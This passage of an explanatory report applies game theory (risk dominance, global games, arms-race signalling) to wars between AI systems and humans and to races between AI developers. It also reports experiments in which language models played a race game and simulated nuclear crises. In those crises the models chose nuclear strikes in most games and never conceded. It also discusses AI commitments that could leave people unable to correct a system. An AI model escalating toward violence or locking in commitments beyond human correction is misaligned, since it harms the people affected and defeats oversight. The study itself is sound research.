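| | Other side fights a limited war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight a limited war** | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Fight a total war** | 0.3 | 0.1 |

These are the payoffs to the side choosing the row. Limiting the war is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more likely than not to limit it too. Schelling argued that human enemies often limit wars without talking, by settling on an obvious boundary such as a coastline or a ban on one type of weapon. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, in which case the usual boundaries would protect only the human side. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems some land of their own, so that each side would have something similar that the other could avoid attacking.

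### Could AI systems bargain better than states?

The same technology might remove both causes of war. Rendall and his co-authors note that AGI could provide better information, help monitor arms-control agreements and let countries make binding commitments. An AI system might also be able to prove its intentions to a rival by showing its code, which a government has no equivalent way to do.

Much of the uncertainty could disappear if AI systems could prove their strength. Suppose a system has a 20%, 40% or 60% chance of winning, and its rival considers each equally likely. If the system reveals nothing, the rival assumes the average of 40%. A system with a 60% chance therefore gains by proving it. The average for systems that stay silent then falls to 30%, so a system with a 40% chance also gains by proving it. The rival can then infer that a system that stays silent has a 20% chance.

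This works only if revealing strength doesn't reduce it. A system that planned to win by exploiting a flaw in its rival's software would lose that advantage by describing the flaw. It would need an inspector that both sides trusted to examine the plan and report only its chance of success. Two AI systems might build one. People would find such an inspector much harder to trust, because they can't yet reliably tell what a trained system is planning.

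Binding promises would prevent an attack only if they guaranteed the declining side enough of the prize. With a war cost of 0.2, a state that now has an even chance of winning would need 22% of it. People with a 90% chance of defeating AI today would need about 67%.

Patell and Guest describe what such a promise about a state's AI systems would involve. Developers can train a system to refuse to help crush another country, but anyone with access to the finished model can easily undo that training. The rival would have to check that nobody had altered the system and that no secret system existed elsewhere. The promise would also have to bind every successor that the system helped to build. Binding successors might leave people unable to correct a system whose goals turned out to be wrong, and could make a bad rule permanent.

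More credible commitments could also encourage new demands. Patell and Guest warn that if the United States could bind itself credibly, its adversaries might try to force it into promises that went well beyond leaving them alone. AI systems that could bind themselves would face the same pressure, and would also be tempted to enter a commitment race.

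## Which equilibrium is played when payoffs are uncertain

Two states that want only peace and expect no change in the balance of power can still end up at war. The mutual destruction game has one equilibrium in which both sides hold and another in which both attack. Which equilibrium the rivals reach depends on how much each side knows about the payoffs and about what the other side knows.

### The better equilibrium and the safer one

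In the earlier example, peace is worth 10 to each side. A lone attacker gets *t* and its victim gets −20. If both attack, each gets *t* − 11, so war is worth −5 to each side when *t* is 6.

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria. Payoff dominance favours an equilibrium that is better for every player, which here is peace. Risk dominance favours the equilibrium whose choices are safer for players who are unsure what the others will do. With two players, one calculates what each would lose by being the only one to abandon an equilibrium, then multiplies the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

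A side that attacks while the other stays peaceful gets 6 instead of 10, a loss of 4. If it stays peaceful while the other attacks, it gets −20 instead of −5, a loss of 15. Multiplying the two sides' losses gives 16 for peace and 225 for war, so attacking is risk-dominant.

When both sides have the same payoffs, a quicker test is to suppose that the rival is equally likely to hold or attack. At *t* = 6, holding then averages −5 and attacking averages 0.5, so attacking is safer. Equivalently, holding is safer only if (10 − *t*)/19, the highest chance of attack at which a side still holds, is above one half, and at *t* = 6 it is 0.21.

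Payoff dominance and risk dominance therefore select different equilibria in this game. Elgazzar (2024), in *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains that Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance absolute priority and used risk dominance only when payoff dominance couldn't select an equilibrium. On that view, two rational rivals would hold. But this requires each to be confident that the other sees the same game, and the argument for risk dominance starts from small doubts about that.

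### Shared doubt and private doubt

No government knows exactly what it would gain from a surprise attack. Suppose *t* is equally likely to be 0 or 12, and both sides have the same evidence. There is a 50% chance that attacking is the best choice whatever the rival does. But each side has to choose based on the average, which is 6, so the game still has the same two equilibria, and peace remains possible even though the shared uncertainty is large.

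Doubt has a different effect if each side has its own evidence. Each relies on its own spies, generals and simulations, so their estimates of *t* will differ slightly. Game theorists call this a global game, in which each player sees the payoffs only through its own slightly inaccurate signal. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) introduced the idea. It proved that in games with two players and two choices each, rational players end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors in their signals shrink towards zero, even if another equilibrium is better for both.

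Their main example concerned two players deciding whether to invest in a project that pays off only if both invest. The attack game works the same way, with holding in place of investing.

### How fear spreads from the extremes

Suppose each side's estimate of *t* has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1, and before seeing any evidence, each side considers every value of *t* equally likely. Each side's best guess of *t* is then its own estimate, and it considers its rival's estimate equally likely to be higher or lower.

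As before, a side that puts *t* above 10 attacks whatever it expects of its rival, and one that puts *t* below −9 holds.

A side whose estimate is 9.9 would hold if it were sure that its rival would hold, since 10 is better than 9.9. But there is a 47% chance that the rival's estimate is above 10, in which case the rival is certain to attack. Holding therefore yields about −4 on average and attacking about 5, so this side attacks too. The same reasoning applies to any estimate above about 8.2. At the other end, a side whose estimate is just above −9 holds because there is a good chance that its rival will hold. This reasoning applies to estimates up to about −7.2.

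Each side can work this out about the other, so the reasoning starts again from the new limits:

| Round | A side attacks if its estimate is above | A side holds if its estimate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −9 |
| 2 | 8.2 | −7.2 |
| 3 | 6.8 | −5.8 |
| 4 | 5.7 | −4.7 |
| 5 | 4.9 | −3.9 |

Both limits come within 0.1 of 0.5 in fewer than thirty rounds and eventually converge to 0.5. A side with an estimate of exactly 0.5 thinks its rival is equally likely to hold or attack, and gets −5 on average from either choice. In the only pair of strategies that survives, each side holds if its estimate is below 0.5 and attacks if it is above.

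By the fourth round, a side attacks if it estimates *t* at 6. It may be practically certain that *t* is nowhere near 10, and that its rival knows this. But it can't be certain that its rival is certain of it, and so on through further layers of belief. More accurate estimates shorten each round's step but don't stop the process, so the limits still meet at 0.5.

The result is often bad for both sides. If *t* is 2, a side that attacked a peaceful rival would lose 8 points, and both sides know this to within a small error. They attack anyway and get −9 each. In the lecture notes *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty*, Levin (2006) makes the same point about investment, where players who decide alone often miss the outcome that is best for both. In the attack game, peace is better for both sides whenever *t* is below 21, but they reach it only if *t* is below 0.5.

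Governments don't reason through thirty rounds, but Morris and Shin (2000) argue in *Global Games*, a survey of the field, that the theory doesn't require them to. A player that knows nothing about its rival's intentions will behave exactly as the theory predicts if it treats the rival's two choices as equally likely and picks the better response. The prediction would fail only if a government had some reason to trust its rival more than those even odds imply.

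### Making peace the safer choice

The cutoff of 0.5 is halfway between the starting limits of −9 and 10, so shifting either limit by some amount shifts the cutoff by half that amount.

Suppose a state protects its people and weapons so that a surprise attack leaves it with −8 instead of −20, and its rival does the same. Holding is then best whatever the rival does for any *t* below 3, and the cutoff rises to 6.5. With *t* at 6, both sides now hold. Each would lose 4 by abandoning peace alone but only 3 by abandoning war alone, so peace is risk-dominant. Protection that reduced the damage only to −10 would not be enough, because the cutoff would be 5.5, which is below 6.

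If both sides knew the payoffs exactly, this protection would not affect which equilibria exist, because neither side suffers a one-sided attack in either one. When payoffs are uncertain, the size of the loss from such an attack matters because each side has to consider what happens if it guesses wrong.

A second strike can also deter an attack. Certain retaliation lowers *t* from 6 to −3, well below the cutoff of 0.5. Retaliation must be at least 61% likely for *t* to fall to the cutoff. If it is 50% likely, *t* is 1.5 and both sides attack, even though each would hold if it thought the chance of being attacked was below 45%.

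### Who concedes in the backdown game

Payoff dominance can't select an equilibrium in a backdown game, because each side prefers the one in which the other concedes. In the original version, a side gains 10 by winning, loses 10 by conceding and loses 100 in a fight. In either equilibrium, the side that stands firm would lose 10 by switching, and the side that concedes would lose 90. Risk dominance compares the products of these losses, which are 900 in both equilibria, so it favors neither. When the products are equal, by Elgazzar's account, risk dominance selects the equilibrium in which both sides choose at random.

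Suppose A would gain 20 by winning instead of 10:

| | A's loss from abandoning it | B's loss from abandoning it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A stands firm, B concedes** | 20 | 90 | 1,800 |
| **B stands firm, A concedes** | 90 | 10 | 900 |

The equilibrium in which B concedes is now risk-dominant. The side that values victory more wins without a fight, as Fearon expected of disputes between nuclear powers.

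The criterion also gives a more believable result when one side has more to lose. If A would lose 1,000 in a fight and B would lose 100, the products are 900 for A standing firm and 9,900 for B standing firm, so A concedes. In the random equilibrium, A wins about eleven times as often as B with the same losses.

One weakness of the criterion is that a tiny difference in stakes determines who concedes. If A would gain 10.1 by winning and B would gain 10, B always concedes. But when the stakes are that close, each side might conclude from its own evidence that it has more to gain, and then both would stand firm. Elgazzar adds that the criterion requires players with similar attitudes to risk, which a cautious government and a reckless one don't have.

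### Weapons that deter and weapons that frighten

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) uses a global game to study when weapons keep the peace. Two groups decide in each period whether to attack. As long as neither does, both enjoy the benefits of peace and the game continues. If either attacks, they fight and the game ends.

They separate two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is what a group gains by attacking a peaceful rival instead of keeping the peace. The pre-emptive motive is the first-strike advantage from the mutual destruction game. If both groups know the payoffs exactly, peace is possible as long as the predatory motive is negative, however strong the pre-emptive one is. If each group has its own slightly inaccurate view of them, peace between equal groups is possible only if the two motives add up to less than zero. In the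 attack game, the predatory motive is *t* − 10 and the pre-emptive motive is *t* + 9. Their sum is negative when *t* is below 0.5, the same cutoff as before.

In this model, by contrast, the groups are unsure about the value of peace, which a group does not receive if the other attacks. A group that expects an attack therefore does better by attacking, however valuable peace might be. This means war is always an equilibrium, although private doubt can rule out peace as one.

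More destructive weapons weaken the predatory motive, since they make any war worse for the attacker. But they may hurt the victim of a surprise attack even more, which strengthens the pre-emptive motive. The following numbers, with peace worth 10, illustrate this:

| Weapons | Attack first | Both attack | Struck first | Predatory motive | Pre-emptive motive | Sum | Can peace last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
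| Light | 0 | −11 | −20 | −10 | 9 | −1 | Yes |
| Intermediate | −2 | −13 | −26 | −12 | 13 | 1 | No |
| Very destructive | −100 | −101 | −102 | −110 | 1 | −109 | Yes |

If everyone knew the payoffs exactly, each step down the table would make peace easier to keep. When each side has private doubts about the payoffs, the intermediate weapons are the most dangerous. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this may be why nuclear weapons seem to have helped prevent a direct clash between the superpowers, while semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa. A cyberweapon that could blind a rival for a day but do little lasting damage might belong in the middle row, because it would mainly hurt whichever side was hit first.

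The same reasoning changes the usual view of unequal strength. Suppose peace is worth 10 to each of two equal sides, and each gets 2 by attacking first, −9 if both attack and −20 if struck first. A side loses 8 if it alone abandons peace and 11 if it alone abandons war, so peace cannot last. Now suppose one side is much stronger. Peace is still worth 10 to each, but the stronger side gets 6, 5 and 3 in the other three cases, and the weaker side gets −17, −19 and −20. The losses from abandoning peace are 4 and 27, with a product of 108, while those from abandoning war are 2 and 1, with a product of 2. Peace is now possible because the stronger side has little to fear from being struck first and the weaker side has little to gain from striking first.

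But the weaker side must still be able to do some damage. If the stronger side's payoff from attacking first rose above 10, it would attack for gain. The model also holds each side's strength constant, so it doesn't cover a weaker side that is still declining and has a motive to attack preventively.

If both sides know the payoffs, a promise by other countries to stop a war after some delay makes war more likely, because it shortens the punishment that deters an attacker. If each side is privately unsure of the payoffs, the promise can also reassure a side that fears being struck first. In the example with equal sides, suppose intervention raises the payoffs to 3 for attacking first, −8 if both attack and −14 for being struck first. The loss from abandoning peace falls to 7, but the loss from abandoning war falls to 6, so peace becomes possible. Chassang and Padro i Miquel found that late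 intervention is most useful in wars where the victim of the first strike would otherwise fall further behind. If victims can recover and hit back effectively, only early intervention helps.

### A small chance of a hostile rival

In the games so far, both sides are trying to estimate the same payoffs, but they may instead be unsure about each other's motives. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) studies two states that each decide whether to build new weapons. A state that stays unarmed while its rival arms suffers a loss. Building also has drawbacks, which may be financial, political or moral, and each state knows only its own. For a few hostile states, these drawbacks are so small that they would build whatever their rivals did, because they value being better armed. All the rest would prefer that nobody build.

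Suppose that being the only unarmed side is a loss of 10, being the only armed side is a gain of 0.4, and the cost of building is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8. The 5% of states with costs below 0.4 are hostile, meaning they arm whatever their rival does. Every other state therefore faces at least a 5% chance that its rival will arm, so states with costs below 0.88 arm too. The share that arms is now 11%, which gives more states reason to arm, and the share climbs to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. If fewer than one state in a thousand were hostile, the process would take nearly thirty rounds, but every state would still arm.

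The mutual destruction game with three kinds of state worked similarly, and Schelling had described the idea long before. Baliga and Sjöström added the exact condition under which fear spreads to every state. For every possible cost of arming, the share of states with lower costs times the loss from being the only unarmed side must be at least that cost. This condition always holds when costs are spread evenly. It fails if 5% of states are hostile and all the others have costs between 6 and 8, because a 5% chance of facing an armed rival isn't enough to frighten any of the others, so the fear doesn't spread.

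The spiral also requires each state to be uncertain about the other. If one state's costs are publicly known and it isn't hostile, its rival has no reason to expect it to arm out of greed, and both can stay unarmed as long as hostile states are rare. The signalling game in *Demonstrating Restraint* has no such spiral because only the leader has private information.

### When talk helps

Baliga and Sjöström showed that talking can be useful in this situation, even though every state has a reason to sound peaceful. Each state wants its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, but states also differ in how much they want to avoid guessing wrong about what the rival will do, and this difference is why talk can be useful.

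Take the same example, but let the gain from being the only armed side be about 0.006, so that fewer than one state in a thousand is hostile. Before deciding whether to build, each state calls itself a hawk or a dove:

| Kind of state | Cost of building | Share of states | What it says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 0.40 | 5.0% | Dove |
| Fairly tough | 0.40 to 0.51 | 1.4% | Hawk |
| Normal | Above 0.51 | 93.6% | Dove |

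If both states say "hawk", neither builds. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", the normal states stay unarmed and the very tough ones build.

No state gains by saying something else. A very tough state will build in any case, so it wants its rival unarmed and pretends to be a dove. A normal state accepts a 5% chance of facing such an impostor, an average loss of 0.5, because it would lose more by building. A fairly tough state would lose slightly less by building than by taking that chance, so it says "hawk". This usually leads both sides to build, but it ensures that the state is never the only one unarmed.

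In this example, every state builds if states can't talk, but if they can, neither state builds in about 88% of pairs. This depends on keeping the fairly tough states out of the group that says "dove", so that too few states with low costs remain in it to make the normal ones build out of fear.

Baliga and Sjöström find all three kinds of behaviour in history. Winston Churchill's offer of a "naval holiday" for 1913 was a sincere dovish message, which Germany rejected. Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain was an insincere dovish message. Ronald Reagan began as a hawk and later reached successful arms control agreements with the Soviet Union. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the labels depend on what each leader did later.

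Talk can't do much if striking first brings a large advantage. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the players would then probably be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and no message would stop a state that wants to attack a peaceful rival. Their result applies better to an AI race in which each developer would be content to go slowly if it could trust the other than to one in which either could disable the other overnight.

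### What a public report changes

Private estimates lead to a single outcome because neither side knows exactly what the other has seen. A public report gives both sides some of the same information, and Morris and Shin worked out how this changes the result.

Suppose both sides in the attack game read a public report that estimates *t* with a typical error of 5, and each also has its own estimate with a typical error of 1. There is still only one equilibrium, but the report has much more influence than its accuracy warrants. If the report puts *t* at 6 and a side's own estimate is 0, that side weighs the two by their accuracy and expects *t* to be about 0.2, below the usual cutoff of 0.5. It still attacks, because it knows its rival has read the same alarming report and is probably more worried than the rival's own evidence would justify.

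After such a report, a side holds only if its private estimate is below about −1.3. If the report merely provided evidence about *t*, the cutoff would be about 0.3. The report shifts the cutoff about eight times as far as it would if neither side had to think about the other's reaction. Morris and Shin call this effect the publicity multiplier. It also applies to reassuring reports, so one that put *t* at −5 would let a side hold with an estimate of up to 2.3.

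If the public report is accurate enough, the game no longer has a single equilibrium. Suppose the report's typical error falls from 5 to 2, and its estimate of *t* is 0.5. The game then has an equilibrium in which each side holds unless it expects *t* to be above about 8.9, and another in which each side attacks unless it expects *t* to be below about −7.9. Improving each side's private estimates, so that their typical error falls from 1 to 0.5, would restore a single equilibrium. The number of equilibria therefore depends on how accurate public information is compared with private information.

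Shared simulations of the kind Sarah Kreps imagined would make uncertainty more public. If two rivals used the same model to estimate what an attack would achieve, they would share its errors and know each other's conclusions. That could make peace possible where private estimates would have ruled it out, but it could also make war possible where they would have ensured peace, and a single alarming result would frighten both sides at once.

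### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

The method depends on the possibility that *t* is below 0 or above 8, which both sides may consider very remote. If both knew for certain that *t* was between 0 and 8, no estimate would make attacking or holding the best choice whatever the other side did. The process by which fear spreads would then have no starting point at either end, and both equilibria would survive, however small and private the errors.

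The outcome also depends on whether the uncertainty concerns a common fact or each side's own motives. Take two states in the arms race example for which building costs 7. Each would lose about 7 by building when the other stays unarmed, and only 3 by staying unarmed when the other builds, so peace is risk-dominant. If each had a slightly inaccurate view of both states' costs, Carlsson and van Damme's result implies that both would stay unarmed. With the same payoffs, both build if each knows only that its rival's cost could be anything from 0 to 8.

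Larger games are even harder to predict. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that a single outcome survives in games with any number of players and choices, provided that each player has more reason to choose a higher action when others do. But which outcome survives may depend on fine details of the errors, such as whether large mistakes are more common in one direction. Nobody could measure these details in the intelligence estimates of several governments. Levin notes that some games have an equilibrium that survives whatever form the errors take, so predictions about those games are safer.

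Repetition also weakens the result, as in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, where war always remains possible. The method is therefore easier to defend as a way to find out which kinds of peace are fragile than as a way to predict when they will fail.

### AI races with two equilibria

No published study appears to have modelled rival AI developers as a global game. Engineers have applied the method to the design of AI systems whose many parts must act together on imperfect signals, as in *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations* (2025), but those parts are not rivals.

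The closest work on AI competition uses risk dominance alone. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a population of developers who tend to copy whatever strategy is doing well. In a large population, risk dominance determines which of two strategies is more likely to displace the other. The paper's results change little if an unsafe developer's disaster also harms its careful competitor, especially when powerful AI is expected soon. When powerful AI is further off, shared harm makes unsafe development dominant in a wider range of cases.

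Risk dominance also applies to the races described earlier, most of which have two equilibria when the danger is high. In Abraham and her colleagues' example, careful development by both countries becomes an equilibrium once the loss from a disaster exceeds 2.4. If that loss is 4, a country loses 1.6 by being the only one to abandon care and 2.4 by being the only one to abandon the race, so racing is risk-dominant. Care becomes risk-dominant only when the loss from a disaster exceeds 4.8. In the example of a pause where victory is worth 10 and a disaster is a loss of 90, a pause is possible once the chance of disaster passes 10%, but it becomes risk-dominant only at about 18%.

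Suppose each government in the pause example had its own slightly inaccurate estimate of that chance. A government with an estimate below 10% would race whatever it expected its rival to do. One with an estimate slightly above 10% would race too, for fear that its rival's estimate was below 10%, and the same reasoning would extend to higher estimates, up to 18%. A government that put the danger at 15% would therefore race, although it would prefer a mutual pause. Above 18%, a pause would be possible but not guaranteed, because a government that expects its rival to race always does better to race too.

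The moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues is more favourable to pausing. In their contest between equals, racing and pausing are both possible outcomes if a catastrophe is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, and they leave the choice between the two to diplomatic trust and signalling. By the test of equal odds, pausing becomes the safer choice at a ratio of about 2.9. Because only racing is possible below the range and only pausing above it, small private doubts about the payoffs would make 2.9 the dividing line. Developers would then pause across most of the range.

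These calculations assume that each side has only two choices, and adding more can remove an equilibrium. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a race in which the winner may suffer a private disaster if it has cut corners. When developers can respond to their rival's earlier choices, always being safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can cut corners in one round, be careful from then on, and win by half a step at almost no risk. When the risk of disaster is very high, the only equilibrium is for each developer to begin safely and then copy its rival.

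Two other studies from 2026 model races that unfold over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* responds to Dario Amodei's call to pace the frontier. In its model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far AI capability is ahead of it. In one equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader races to a certain distance ahead of safety and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Firms that are level both pause unless they have already gone too far. This pacing is easier to sustain when safety research advances faster, the danger is greater, or the firms are more patient. But there is still an equilibrium in which both firms race, even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

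*Racing to Ruin* (2026) shows how much firms can gain by watching each other. If each firm can see exactly what the other is doing, both stop by a certain level of technology in every equilibrium. A firm that reaches this level knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. There may still be several equilibria, but in all of them the race ends within a fixed range. A firm that observes its rival's actions has less to guess than one that observes only the payoffs, because it can decide whether to stop after seeing what its rival has done.

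## How people and language models play these games

Researchers have put volunteers and language models into simplified races and standoffs, because nobody has yet observed two states threatening each other over superintelligence. In these games, they can compare the players' behavior with the equilibrium predictions.

### The race game and its equilibria

The race game with the most human data is based on a population model without human players, from *To regulate or not* (2019) by The Anh Han and colleagues. Elias Fernández Domingos and Han later turned the model into an experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

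Two participants each play a company. In every round, both choose between safe development, which moves a company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. Each round also brings a small income. The companies divide 4 points in proportion to their speed, and a safe company pays 1 point for its precautions:

| Income of the company choosing the row | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
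|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last. The company in front at the end wins 100 points, and if the two are tied, each gets 50.

The winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned in the race. The chance of this is the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group of participants. At a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner that made half its moves unsafely has a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser always keeps its income.

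If each company makes the same move in every round, one company's average total is as follows:

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe, rival always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always safe, rival always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, the game is Deadlock, because the companies do slightly better when both are unsafe than when both are safe. At 60% and 90% it is an assurance game, with one equilibrium where both are safe and another where both are unsafe. The unsafe equilibrium is risk-dominant at 60%, and the safe one is at 90%. The game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma if the maximum risk were between about 13% and 51%, but the experiment didn't include that range.

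Participants could see and respond to what their rival had done, so Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one opening with a safe move and the other with an unsafe one. With these strategies included, both companies are unsafe in every round in the equilibria at 10% and 60%. At 90%, both open with a safe move and then copy each other, so neither is ever unsafe.

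The copying strategy does well at a maximum risk of 90% because losing the race then earns more than tying with an unsafe rival. Against a rival that is always unsafe, a company that opens safely and then copies stays half a step behind for the whole race. It never wins, so it never risks a setback, and it collects an average income of 16.6. If it had been unsafe from the start, it would have tied, which is worth 27 at a maximum risk of 60% but only 7 at 90%.

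### What participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. From the second round onwards, they behaved like this:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe moves in equilibrium | Unsafe moves by participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 0% | 56% |

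The equilibrium changes completely between 60% and 90%, but the participants' behaviour didn't change. At 90%, a winner who had made 56% of their moves unsafely had about a 50% chance of losing everything.

The researchers had registered the comparison between 60% and 90% in advance. They added the 10% group later, after the first results surprised them. People in that group took more risks, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In an analysis that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference in risk-taking was no longer statistically significant. Attitude to risk, which the researchers measured by asking each person to pick one of six gambles, didn't predict unsafe moves.

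The rival's last move was the best predictor of a participant's choice. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. This fits the copying strategies, and it means one unsafe move could set off a run of them. But all the measured factors together explained only a small part of the variation between choices.

The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, so those behind took more risks. This result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another, and it disappeared when the participant's own last move had been unsafe. Across all situations, participants who were ahead were slightly more likely to make an unsafe move, although chance could explain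 that.

Trailing players might take risks to earn more money, not only because they fear losing. An unsafe move always adds 1.4 points to a company's income for the round, and a company that is too far behind to win can't suffer a setback. A trailing player who cared only about money would therefore also choose unsafe moves, but the leader has a prize to protect. The moratorium model of Roussel and his colleagues contains a similar case, in which a laggard races while a frontrunner with a comfortable lead does better to pause.

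Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players imitate successful strategies, and it reproduced the general pattern across the three risk levels. This is only modest support for the model, because they added the strategy that starts with an unsafe move after seeing many participants start that way, and because the model fitted best when players were only weakly drawn to successful strategies and often switched at random.

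The experiment provides little evidence about catastrophe. Its setback affects only the winner, whereas a real loss of control could also harm the loser, as it does in the models by Tan and by Abraham and her colleagues. The prize was worth £2, and participants couldn't talk, inspect each other or attack. The labels on their buttons, "SAFE" and "UNSAFE", may have influenced their choices. The results on copying and falling behind came from analyses that the researchers had not planned.

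### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models. They kept the three risk levels and added races with three, four and five companies.

They first checked whether the models understood the game, using 41 questions about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs. A model could recite the rules and still lose track of the race or miscalculate what a move was worth. That calculation takes several steps. Suppose a company has made two unsafe moves in four rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. If the company wins and the race ends after the fifth round, its risk will be 36% if it plays safe in that round and 54% if it doesn't. It has to weigh that increase against the chance that it needs the extra half step to win.

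Some models changed their later moves when Pham and colleagues supplied correct arithmetic. Relabeling the two options could also change models' moves, even though the game stayed the same. An unsafe move by a language model may therefore reflect an arithmetic mistake or a reaction to a word rather than a willingness to take risks.

The models had no common strategy. Some had similar average rates of unsafe play but responded differently to the risk level, the rival's last move and their own position. People played in more varied ways, while the models tended towards extremes. Averages can miss this difference, because a group in which half the players are always safe and half are always unsafe has the same 50% average as a group in which everyone mixes the two equally. But at a maximum risk of 90%, a winner who always played unsafe has a 90% chance of a setback, compared with 45% for a winner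 who mixed equally.

In equilibrium, players switch from unsafe to safe play as the risk rises from 60% to 90%. A language model that made this switch would be closer to the theory than the human participants were, but it might be reacting to the larger number in the prompt rather than following the theory's reasoning. The questions about the state of the race help distinguish these explanations.

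Adding more companies produced no steady trend towards safe or unsafe play. The comparison is also hard to interpret because extra companies change the payoffs. The companies still divide 4 points per round, and each safe company loses 1 point for taking precautions. With two safe companies, each gains 1 point per round, but with five, each loses 0.2. A model that took more risks in a larger race might be reacting to the lower income rather than the number of rivals.

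The researchers also varied the description of the executive each model played. Executives differed in how willing they were to gamble and in whether they believed that rivals did better through mutual restraint or only at each other's expense. In the larger races, the link between a company's position and its unsafe play depended on both the model and this description. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

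### Simulated nuclear crises

Players in the race game cannot threaten a rival. By contrast, in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. This is the simulation mentioned earlier, in which Gemini misjudged its opponent.

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself. One country had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army.

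In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from an escalation ladder, a list of 30 actions from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, inspired by the strategist Herman Kahn. The simulation gave each action a hidden score:

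| Score | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight kinds of concession, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to positions held before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear warnings, deployments, demonstrations and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes, from one limited strike to a wider campaign |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to attack cities |
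| 1,000 | All-out nuclear war |

When a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would move it one to three steps further up the escalation ladder. Only that model was told the extra escalation was accidental.

### How often the models went nuclear

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95% of the games. That figure counts every action scored 450 or above, including the two threats to attack cities, so the share of games with an actual strike may be a little lower. Claude took such an action in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

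All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, in the fourth turn of a crisis in which it believed its rival was about to strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated its move from a lower step. Claude never went beyond threatening cities.

None of the models ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. They sometimes became less aggressive, but the mildest action any of them took, in 6.9% of choices, was to return to the positions held before the crisis.

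Equilibrium play in Chicken and in Powell's brinkmanship models involves conceding at least some of the time. If Payne's games were versions of Chicken, which depends on what their rules rewarded, the language models played them badly.

### What the rules rewarded

In each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and it gained more if the gap was larger. A side won as soon as it led by 5 points. The game also ended if one side surrendered, if both chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn, or after the last turn, when the side with more territory won. The two sides could not end the game by agreement. A model that made a concession would usually lose ground and get nothing in return.

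In Chicken, a fight is worse than backing down, whereas the rules of Payne's game stated no harm from fighting that was clearly worse than defeat. Nuclear strikes weakened both armies, but a side with a ruined army could still win. Judged by the score alone, escalating further than the rival was a good move at almost every level. The models' restraint near the top therefore needs explaining as much as their escalation does.

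Another rule may have encouraged nuclear strikes. A threat to attack cities counted in the territorial score as only an ordinary nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne intended this to make a threat's weight depend on action, but it also made threats against cities more valuable after the first nuclear strike.

However, the rules didn't force either side to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond warning that it might use nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and the other models beat it by escalating further.

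### Prompts and deadlines

The descriptions of the crises made backing down sound disastrous. In one, allies would desert a leader who appeared weak. In another, defeat would end the regime. In the first-strike crisis, models were told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", and that hesitation meant annihilation. Taken at face value, this describes a mutual destruction game with a large first-strike advantage rather than Chicken.

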